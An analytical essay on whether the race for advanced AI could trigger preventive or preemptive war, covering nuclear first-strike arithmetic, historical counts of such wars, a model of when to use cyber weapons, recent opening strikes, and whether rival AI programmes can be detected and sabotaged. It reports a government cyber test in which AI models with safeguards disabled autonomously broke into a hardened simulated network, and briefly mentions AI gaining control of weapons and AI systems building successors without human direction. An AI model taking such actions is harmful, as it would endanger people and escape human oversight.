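An attacker would need to be very confident of destroying all its opponent's nuclear missiles. In the earlier example of the contested province, suppose a nuclear attack does its victim damage equal to five times the province's value, and the other losses from war equal a tenth of that value. The attacker wins the province if it destroys every missile. If any missile survives, the attacker has only an even chance of winning and suffers the full nuclear damage. It will prefer attacking to a peaceful half share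 only if it is about 93 percent sure of destroying them all. Against 100 missiles, that requires a success rate above 99.92 percent for each one.

Edward Geist of RAND makes a related argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon discusses with approval. To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine readings from many sensors, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this task may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could finish it in a useful time. Even a quantum computer might not be enough. Fearon notes that this claim is stronger than his own, which is only that AGI is unlikely to make such a strike dependable.

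The work of matching sensor readings can grow quickly. If three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles but cannot identify them, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the three sets of readings. A good program would not check them all, but no known method always finds the best match quickly for problems of this kind. Decoys make matching harder because each convincing one adds another object to track. If a state hides its 100 missiles among 900 decoys and the attacker can't tell them apart, the attacker has to hit all 1,000 targets to be sure of destroying the missiles.

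Intractability is sometimes a weaker barrier than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly. An approximate answer would be enough for an army hunting tanks, which can miss a few, but not for a disarming strike, because a single missed submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities. The defender can also make the problem harder, and AI can help it hide. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception.

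### What this means for each motive

The nuclear argument counts against preventive war in two ways. The declining side's own weapons limit what a stronger rival could later take from it, so it has less to fear from decline. The rival's weapons also mean that attacking would do the declining side far more harm. In the earlier model of prevention, the declining state, B, attacked its rival, A, because war was worth 5 to B and the best available peace was worth 3.70. If A could reply with a nuclear attack that did B harm equal to five times the value of the whole prize, war would be worth −45 to B, which is worse than giving up everything.

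But Fearon's argument applies less well to the small or secret attacks that Mueller thinks nuclear weapons might not deter. Fearon also accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A rival might go to war to prevent losses like these even if it did not fear conquest. States without nuclear weapons have neither form of protection unless an ally provides it.

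The argument that preemption is unlikely to start a great-power war is stronger in calm times than in a crisis. Fearon thinks that even a leader who came to believe a disarming strike could succeed would be unlikely to plan one outside a crisis. He worries more about an intense crisis or the first days of a war, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

In the province example, the attacker needed to be 93 percent sure of success because it would be giving up a peaceful half share. Now suppose it thinks there is a 47 percent chance that the enemy is about to attack, and that an enemy attack would leave it with an even chance of winning but the full nuclear damage. It will then strike first even if it has only an even chance of destroying every missile. That is a high estimate of the risk of attack, but leaders in a severe crisis might reach it.

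Fearon's remedy is to make retaliatory forces harder to destroy, though he warns that the arms racing this involves could itself be dangerous. He also doubts that AI would generally favour the attacker in conventional war. Better sensors and weapons should help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory. Cyber intrusions could discourage attacks, since a government unsure whether its own systems are compromised has less reason to trust a complicated plan. This would not hold if one side could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the other side's networks, and Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

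### False beliefs about AI

Fearon's case is about what AGI could do, but Mueller's point is that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. That applies to both preemptive and preventive motives. Geist himself warned that new AI capabilities "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate" (World Economic Forum, 2018).

Because a disarming strike cannot be tested, false beliefs about it are more dangerous on the defender's side. The attacker has reason to doubt that the strike would work, but the defender has no proof that it would fail and may fear it. Fearon's argument is therefore more reassuring about governments that are considering a disarming strike than about governments that fear one.

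Like Horowitz, AI Frontiers argues that the early stages of an arms race are the most dangerous. Before the First World War, many thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but four years of trench warfare showed the opposite. AI capabilities are also harder to count than ships or missiles. China has long deterred the United States with a much smaller nuclear arsenal, now about 600 warheads to America's 3,700. But policymakers seem to think that a state with the same share, 16 percent, of its rival's AI capability would be helpless. If so, they might not apply the lesson of nuclear deterrence to AI, though Fearon thinks they should.

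A false belief that a disarming strike would work is easier to correct than a false belief about an enemy's secret capabilities. An officer asked to plan the strike would soon have to explain how to deal with submarines at sea. A government worried about secret capabilities has no similar check, and its military may have budgetary reasons to encourage the worry. In the 1950s, Americans came to believe in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither existed.

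### How rarely states preempt

War between great powers has become much less common. According to Levy's *War and Peace* (2017), the past five centuries averaged one such war per decade, but the twentieth century had only three, and there has arguably been none since 1945. If great-power wars still broke out at random at the old average rate, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about one in 3,000. Nuclear weapons are probably not the only explanation, because the decline began before anyone had them.

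Few wars are preemptive. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995) examined interstate wars since 1816 and counted one as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Even these three cases are open to dispute. Germany's preventive motive probably weighed more than its preemptive one in 1914, and historians doubt that Israel feared an imminent attack in 1967. In Korea, China feared that American forces would move against it once they reached the border. The political scientist Richard Betts writes in the Carnegie Council article that they almost certainly would not have. The case still counts under Reiter's rule, which concerns what the attacker feared, whether or not the fear was justified. But under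 a stricter reading of motives, even fewer wars would count as preemptive.

Reiter attributes this rarity largely to the political harm a state suffers by attacking first, such as the loss of foreign support that Golda Meir feared in 1973. Betts emphasises that a government can seldom tell whether an enemy is mobilising to attack or to guard against attack, and that waiting keeps open the possibility that no attack is coming. Game Theory 101 uses the bargaining model to give a simpler reason, which is that first-strike advantages are seldom larger than the losses from war. These explanations are compatible, since political harm is one of the attacker's losses, and doubt about the enemy's intentions makes the benefits of attacking less certain than the losses.

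The political scientist Robert Jervis made a less reassuring argument, that war becomes more likely when technology or geography makes attacking easier and more effective. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranks Jervis's article among the most influential on international relations in the previous 25 years. Jervis's claim is about war in general, so a low count of preemptive wars does not refute it. If AI favours the attacker, it could, by his reasoning, make other kinds of war more likely even if preemption stays rare.

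The low count might also result from precautions. Betts notes that Cold War strategists were mainly concerned with avoiding conditions that could lead to mistaken preemption. They put missiles in silos and submarines partly for this reason. If AI weakened these protections, the past rate would be a poor guide to the future one.

This objection is fair, but it does not explain the whole record. Reiter's count includes more than a century before nuclear weapons, when governments took few precautions of this kind, and he found only one case from that period. But in 1880 no surprise attack could, within an hour, have destroyed a great power's ability to respond. The much faster weapons of the Cold War may have made precautions necessary. The rarity of preemptive wars is also little reassurance, because one of the three Reiter counted was the First World War.

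### Why counts of preventive war differ

No count of preventive wars is as clear as Reiter's count of preemptive ones. The closest is in Lindley's unpublished paper *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), which covers the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 that caused more than 1,000 battle casualties. Lindley used existing databases that record which side attacked first in strength and which side wanted to overturn the status quo. He did not examine leaders' motives, but reasoned that a state that was content with the status quo and attacked anyway must have felt threatened.

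| Attacker | State attacked | Wars | Did the attacker act preemptively or preventively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with the status quo | Wanted to change it | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Content with the status quo | Content with it | 2 | Probably |
| Wanted to change it | Wanted to change it | 9 | Possibly |
| Wanted to change it | Content with it | 53 | No |

The first row gives a minimum of 19 percent, and the first three together give a maximum of 33 percent. Lindley used the attackers' strength to choose a figure in between. Attackers in the first row held an average of 45 percent of the two sides' combined power, and those in the last row held 70 percent. He took this as a sign that threatened states attack out of desperation, while ambitious ones wait until they are stronger. Attackers in the 11 doubtful wars averaged about 52 percent, as expected if eight resembled the weaker group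 and three the stronger. Adding those eight to the 15 wars in the first row gives 23 wars, or 29 percent.

That last step is the weakest part of the estimate. A weak state may attack out of ambition if it is overconfident or expects to achieve surprise, and a strong one may attack because it fears decline, as the leader in an AI race might. The databases also produce strange results. One lists Poland as having started the Second World War, and Lindley's rule counts the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive on the American side. Lindley did not correct such cases, so that nobody could accuse him of picking his results.

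Lindley's method also cannot separate preemptive from preventive motives, because the databases do not record how near a threat was. If Reiter's three preemptive wars are all among Lindley's 23 cases, 20 preventive wars remain, or about 25 percent of all the wars studied. This is probably the best available estimate of how often preventive motives helped start a war, but it is rough because it combines two different ways of counting.

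Other definitions produce very different counts. Levy finds preventive reasoning in many decisions for war but knows of no war that it was enough to cause by itself, so counting only such wars would give zero. Betts thinks preventive wars are common if one accepts the attackers' own reasons. Lindley's rule excludes any state that feared decline but also wanted more territory, if its victim was content with the status quo. Levy would count such a state if the fear of decline affected its decision. The count also depends on what is treated as a single war. A database that treats Korea as one war begun by North Korea does not separately count China's later decision to intervene, which is one of Reiter's three preemptive cases.

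These figures are therefore a limited guide to the danger of war over AI. The 25 percent is how often the motive is present when a war starts, not the chance that a state with the motive will go to war. Estimating that chance would require a list of the times when governments feared decline and kept the peace, and nobody appears to have a complete one.

### From motive to war

Some of the missing cases come from the Cold War, when the United States decided not to attack the Soviet Union and China. Betts notes that the secretary of the navy, a senator and a general were among those who argued for attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, but such proposals never got very far. Within a few years Stalin was dead, and by the early 1970s Mao had become a tacit American ally. Preventive war would have been a certain disaster, fought to avoid a danger that turned out to be temporary.

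Mueller applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the AI race can start a war only if it first gives leaders a reason to want one and deterrence then fails, so that they decide an attack is worth its risks. Most discussion of AI and war concentrates on the reasons leaders might want a war. Mueller and three RAND colleagues, Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examine the possible causes in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Like Burdette and Demelash, they conclude that the risk of preventive attack is low.

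Mueller's two steps assume that somebody decides to fight. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, which counts against the idea of a "flash war" between automated forces. He sets aside the possibility of AI gaining control of weapons on a large scale and starting a war by itself, because he considers it unlikely and avoidable in the near term. But past wars are limited evidence about automated forces, since few of the armies that fought them could have started fighting without a human order.

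The record also covers wars better than smaller attacks. Lindley's threshold of 1,000 battle casualties excludes Israel's raid on Osirak, the standard example of prevention, and it would exclude almost any sabotage of an AI laboratory or data centre. Nuclear deterrence is least reliable against attacks of this size. Both parts of the sceptics' case are therefore compatible with limited preventive strikes, even if a deliberate great-power war remains unlikely.

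## How much a first strike by cyber or autonomous means gains

In the province example, no peaceful deal is safe once the first-strike advantage exceeds 0.2, the two sides' combined loss from fighting. Suppose two states are equally strong, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If whoever attacks first destroys a fraction x of the other's forces, the first-strike advantage is x/(2 − x), which exceeds 0.2 only if the attack destroys more than a third of those forces. Destroying 80 percent of an equal enemy's strength, the share of Arab warplanes that Israel destroyed in 1967, would give an advantage of 0.67.

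### Weapons that spoil

A cyber weapon usually exploits a flaw that the target does not know about. If the target updates its software, or somebody else finds and reports the flaw, the weapon may stop working before anyone has used it. Its owner therefore seems to have more reason to strike early than the owner of a missile, which loses little by sitting in a silo for a year. But using a cyber weapon can reveal the flaw, which is a reason to save the weapon for something important.

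Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this trade-off into a model. A weapon's persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it. Its stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does use it. The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using it now. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds of what later years will bring, so its best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the weapon whenever the stakes are at least that high. The value of the weapon is then

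V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)],

where G(T) is the average gain when the owner uses the weapon, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.

Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and the discount factor w is 0.9. The weapon has a 0.8 chance of surviving the year if it isn't used (its persistence) and a 0.1 chance if it is (its stealth). An owner who uses it every year gets a value of 3.85. One who waits for a 6 gets only 2.60, because the flaw the weapon exploits will often be gone by then. The best policy is to use it when the stakes are 3 or more, which gives 4.29. Using the weapon cuts its chance of surviving the year by 0.7, which lowers its expected future value by 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29, or about 2.7, so the owner should wait when the stakes are only 1 or 2.

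| Weapon | Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes that justify using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is about to fix the flaw | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The flaw will probably last, but an attack would expose it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 |
| The flaw will probably last, and an attack would go unnoticed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The flaw is certain to last if left alone, but an attack might expose it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |

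Waiting is more valuable when a few events matter far more than the rest, as they do in international politics. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the weapon in the second row should wait for stakes of at least 16. The owner would then use the weapon in about one year in three, instead of two in three.

A crisis can reverse this advice. The stakes rise, and the target may start disconnecting networks and searching for intruders. If these measures cut the weapon's persistence to 0.1 and its stealth to 0.05, the owner should use it at once, even for stakes of 1. The owner would feel this pressure to use the weapon even if it expected no attack, so the pressure is preemptive only if the owner expects to lose the weapon in an imminent enemy strike.

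Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge two limits of the model as a guide to war. It treats each year's stakes as independent of the previous year's, although a crisis makes a later war more likely. It also includes only one side's decision, so it cannot show two states frightening each other into attacking.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It put about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges out of action, which probably delayed Iran by six months. The worm relied on four unknown flaws, and losing any of them might have disabled it, so its persistence was probably low. It was also very stealthy by design and escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers do seem to have used the worm quickly. This fits the model, but Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth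 after the event, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it. The attack also didn't start a war. A state with a weapon that is about to expire can use it for sabotage or spying instead.

### What opening strikes have achieved

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they got in through a badly configured remote-access device and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. In about 45 minutes, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline. The attack disabled most of the modems then active in Ukraine on the affected part of the network. Viasat believes the aim was to interrupt service.

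Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within days, but by late March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. It reported no effect on the government users whose service it managed directly. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists press reports in which American officials blamed Russia's military and a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications". Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian forces relied on the consumer service. Russia failed to take Kyiv despite the attack, and nine months after it, Aerospace America found that there was still no agreed public account of what had happened.

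Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases is good evidence of what a surprise attack with cheap drones can do, although it came more than three years into the war and so was not a first strike. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that on June 1, 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near the bases and claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Human operators flew the drones remotely, so the attack does not show what autonomous weapons would add. The plan failed at one of its five targets. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the munitions meant for the Ukrainka base exploded on the way.

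Independent estimates of the damage are lower than Ukraine's. The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025) estimates that the attack most likely put 12 to 14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily. That was about 20 percent of Russia's combat-ready aircraft of the two types hit. Russia no longer makes either type, so it can't replace those it lost.

But Russian air raids grew heavier, from an average of about 90 missiles and drones a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August, and Russia's remaining bombers flew more often than before. The lasting harm to Russia came from moving many of these bombers to the Far East for safety. Missions that had taken four or five hours now took about 23, which wears out old aircraft quickly. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the attack had low stealth, because Russia moved its bombers once it knew how Ukraine had reached them.

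The United States opened two operations in 2026 with cyberattacks, or said that it had. On January 3 the power failed in Caracas while American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited the outage to American "expertise", according to Lawfare. Unnamed officials later told the New York Times that hackers had switched off the city's power and could restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek. The Times report, *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026), adds that Venezuela's military had no sophisticated cyber defences.

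There is also evidence of a physical attack on the power grid. Airwars (2026) quotes Venezuela's state electricity company as saying the attack severely damaged two substations. CyberScoop concludes that the story of a precise cyberattack is too simple. The raid succeeded, but outsiders cannot tell how much the hackers contributed.

On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers" and had disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran*, they helped open the way for strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports that the bombing killed Iran's supreme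 leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials that weekend. Caine did not explain what Cyber Command had done (Breaking Defense, 2026), and no public account establishes how long the effects lasted. Iran was still able to retaliate by bombing Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March.

| Strike | Apparent aim | Effect | How long it lasted | Did it change the war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
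| Viasat, February 2022 | Cut satellite internet | Most active modems in Ukraine on part of the network went offline | Days for the network, weeks for some customers | Not visibly |
| Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | Destroy long-range bombers | 12 to 14 bombers out of service | Permanent for those destroyed | It made raids more costly, but they increased |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Darken the city during a raid | Power cuts, of disputed cause | Minutes in some areas, longer in others | The raid succeeded, but the share due to hacking is unclear |
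| Iran, February 2026 | Blind sensors and cut communications | Disruption, with no details published | Unknown | It helped the bombing, but Iran kept fighting |

RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, written before the details of the Iran war were known, asked whether the war would show that cyber operations are most useful for enabling a first strike. The public evidence so far supports a limited version of that idea. Aircraft and soldiers were decisive in both American operations, and Russia's army could not turn a few days of disruption in Ukraine into a quick victory.

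### What AI systems can break into

AI might make cyberattacks more powerful by relieving a shortage of experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage has been the main constraint on cyber operations, and that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations.

The most demanding public test so far supports his view on the supply of skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An AI model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much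 easier AISI test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Successful runs had a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

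The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

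Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But Haigh added that the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

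That omission matters most for a first strike. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 20 percent of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 1 percent of the time. An attacker who worked faster or hid better would have better chances, but a military attacker would also have to enter many networks, keep its access until the chosen moment and disable them all at once. AISI's test covered one network and ended when the model had gained control. The result is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do to an alert military, though it is strong evidence that breaking in has become cheap.

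AI has helped a defender in at least one case. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's own AI agents helped it detect the intruders almost instantly, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. But the intruders still got in, and a first strike might need only a short time inside.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same AI that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for a defender to fix. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev thought a good cyber weapon might stay usable for years, because other people had independently found only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws discovered in two popular web browsers over three years. They also predicted that if people searched harder for flaws, weapons would not last as long, so states would use them sooner and for lower stakes. AI that searches quickly should have the same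 effect.

If AI speeds up both the discovery and the repair of software flaws, an attacker may still have as many cyber weapons as before. Suppose a state finds ten usable flaws a year and each stays open for two years on average. It will have about 20 at any time. If discovery and repair both become ten times faster, the state will find 100 flaws a year, each will stay open for about ten weeks, and it will still have about 20. It will lose each flaw much sooner but can also replace it much sooner, so the prospect of losing one is a weaker reason to start a war.

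The balance shifts towards the attacker if repair does not keep pace with discovery. If repair becomes only twice as fast in this example, each flaw stays open for a year and the state has about 100 weapons. After a defender finds a flaw, somebody still has to write a patch and install it on every affected machine. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 percent of published flaws still had no patch after a month. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. That may be unrealistic for a radar or a warship, which operators can't easily take out of service for an update.

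Defenders are also unlikely to run out of flaws to fix, because new versions of software bring new ones. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 others about the nature of such conflict. It lists 44 ways in which AI could change cyber conflict but reaches no single answer on which side would gain overall. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article predicts that AI will help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. This is plausible, because attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders have to rebuild old systems. The forecast depends on how much AI speeds up finding flaws compared with fixing them, and nobody seems to have published measurements of that.

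If the forecast is right, the years before defenders catch up would be the most dangerous. A state that expected to lose its access to an enemy's networks would have a reason to use it soon. Burdette and his colleagues at RAND recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI for cyber resilience. A force that can keep operating with intruders in its networks gives an attacker less reason to strike first, even if it never finds them all.

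### Disruption and disarmament

None of these cases demonstrates a first-strike advantage above 0.2 between evenly matched states. Outsiders could best check the damage from the drone attack on Russia's bombers. It hit 20 percent of two types of aircraft, which is much less than 20 percent of Russia's power. Destroying 20 percent of an equal enemy's whole strength would have given an advantage of 0.11. But if machines did the fighting and cut each side's losses to 0.04, as in the earlier example, an attacker would have to destroy only about 15 percent of an equal enemy's strength to leave no safe deal.

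The American operations are poor evidence of first-strike advantage, because the United States is so much stronger than Venezuela or Iran that it could expect to win even if it moved second. If its chance of winning were 98 percent when it attacked first and 93 percent when it did not, the advantage would be only 5 percentage points. Surprise probably mattered much more for capturing Maduro and killing Khamenei, since either man could have hidden if warned. A state whose power depends on a few people might therefore fear a first strike, even one that would not destroy its army.

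Cyberattacks have mainly disrupted their victims, while the drones destroyed weapons without disarming Russia. An attacker could still use disruption to disarm a victim by destroying its weapons before its communications recover. The Viasat attack disrupted service for far longer than the 10 to 30 minutes a ballistic missile takes to arrive. But a nuclear attacker would have to block every route for a launch order, then find and destroy every weapon before any route reopened. In the earlier nuclear example, the attacker had to be about 93 percent sure of success. The drone attack fell far short of that standard, since it put only a fifth of some bombers out of action and missed one base because its munitions blew up on the road.

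## Whether a rival's AI advance can be seen in time and stopped by force

An attack on an AI programme has to achieve less than a disarming nuclear strike, because it only has to keep a rival from growing stronger, not find every weapon. But the attacker has to learn of the rival's advance before it is complete, expect it to bring a large and lasting shift in power, and have some way of stopping it. AI makes all three difficult. Detecting the advance in time may matter most, because a threat to attack deters a rival only if the rival expects to be caught.

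### Why a visible programme might not lead to war

Debs and Monteiro (2014) come close to arguing that a hidden programme is more likely to provoke an attack than one everyone can see. According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they start from the observation that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause a war almost always come from a decision to arm, and seldom from economic growth. Japan and Germany grew quickly in the 1980s but did not build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as a military threat. Iran's economy is not catching up with America's, but an Iranian bomb would transform relations between the two countries.

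Many years can pass between a state's first investment in a nuclear programme and its first weapon, and a stronger rival that knows about the programme can attack in the meantime. A state that expects such an attack has no reason to start. In Fearon's model, the rising side grows stronger whether or not it wants to, but in Debs and Monteiro's model it chooses to arm, so the threat of attack can deter it. In their model, the commitment problem therefore never leads to war if the programme is fully visible. War requires doubt about whether a programme exists, so the attacker may turn out to be wrong.

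Suppose a secret programme would shift 0.3 of the disputed province from B to A, and A would lose 0.05 by pursuing it. B can destroy the programme by attacking, but each side then loses 0.1. B has some chance of detecting a real programme and never gets a false alarm. When B detects a programme, it attacks, since losing 0.1 is better than losing 0.3. When it detects nothing, it has to guess whether a programme exists.

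If detection is unreliable, either side would be worse off if it were predictable. B would attack even without evidence if A always built, so A would do better not to build. But if A never built, B would leave it alone, and A could then build fairly safely. In equilibrium, A builds some of the time, and B sometimes attacks without detecting anything.

| Chance that B detects a programme | A builds one | B attacks, and there is a programme | B attacks, and there is none |
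|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 0.7 | Never | Never | Never |

Better detection mostly reduces mistaken attacks. Once the chance of detection passes 0.625, A expects to lose more from being caught than it would gain from going unnoticed, so it stops building and B has no reason to attack. Detection can therefore keep the peace without being perfect. The percentages are far too high to be forecasts, because B risks little by attacking in this game. If B's losses from attacking would exceed 0.3, B would never attack, so there would also be peace. But with nothing to deter it, A would build whether or not B could see it, and power would shift.

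Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons programme, but the Bush administration believed he did. Kocher reports that the political scientist David Lake asked where the uncertainty was if everyone in the administration was convinced. This is a fair objection to the word "uncertainty", but it is less damaging to the argument. The administration could be certain and wrong because Iraq could not prove that it had no programme. Iran has the same difficulty when it calls its nuclear programme peaceful, since it would say the same if it were seeking weapons.

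Kocher found the theory reassuring about the United States and China. A state can become a nuclear power only once, and China did so in 1964. The main shift left to fear was China building a navy that could operate worldwide, which would take decades and be easy to watch. AGI would be another sudden threshold if it brought the military power its advocates expect, and it would be much harder to watch than a navy.

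### What outsiders can see

The data centres used for the most advanced AI, at least, are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that such AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in facilities too large and hot to put underground easily. Satellites can find them, and governments can try to track the chips that go into them.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that signals visible from outside a data centre could alone show whether its work is civilian or military, or even whether it is authorised. He is more hopeful about combining checks on hardware with checks on software. A chip can carry out only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who knew where the advanced chips were and how their owners had used them could estimate how much computing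 power was left for secret work. They would need the inspected state's cooperation.

Counting chips would also miss improvements in how developers use them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much as chips, computing power and data centres. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on their leading models. Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

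A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead. Washington might also miss a new model design that needed no unusual number of chips. According to AI Frontiers, security at American laboratories is so poor that China can probably watch its rival more easily than the United States can, although leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can usually steal its work too.

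Even a completed AI advance might go unrecognised. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe their monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of those filters, and that even its developers may take time to agree that they have it.

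The game above assumed that B never detects a programme that does not exist. That assumption fails with AI, because a data centre built for customers can look the same as one built for a bid for dominance. B could therefore attack by mistake, and the similarity also weakens deterrence. If B would attack any very large data centre, A cannot protect one by using it harmlessly. To deter a dangerous project, B must be able to treat it differently from a harmless one.

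American companies are building huge data centres in plain view. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a state would not openly build something valuable that it expected its rival to destroy. Washington must therefore believe either that Beijing doesn't expect these buildings to bring a decisive shift in power, or that Beijing thinks an attack would do China more harm than good. Both beliefs fit the sceptics' view that preventive war is unlikely at present, but they offer little reassurance about a breakthrough that Beijing discovers late, when it may have to judge within weeks what an unfamiliar system can do.

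### Choosing when to strike

A state that plans to stop a rival by force needs to know what would justify using it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM, a plan to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns how anyone would recognise such a bid.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast a rival's AI advance with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. AI improves in steps, and each step may be too small to justify a war even if together they would change the balance of power. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require them to change both views.

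Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal does name a trigger, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human direction. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't specified how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

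The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a government that attacks another country's grid knows it is attacking, while a company may hand over its research to AI systems gradually, with no clear moment at which people stop directing it. The change happens inside computers that were already running, so a rival could miss it even if both governments had agreed where the line was. The trigger is clearer than "AGI", which people define differently, but a government would still need good access to what happens in a laboratory to apply it.

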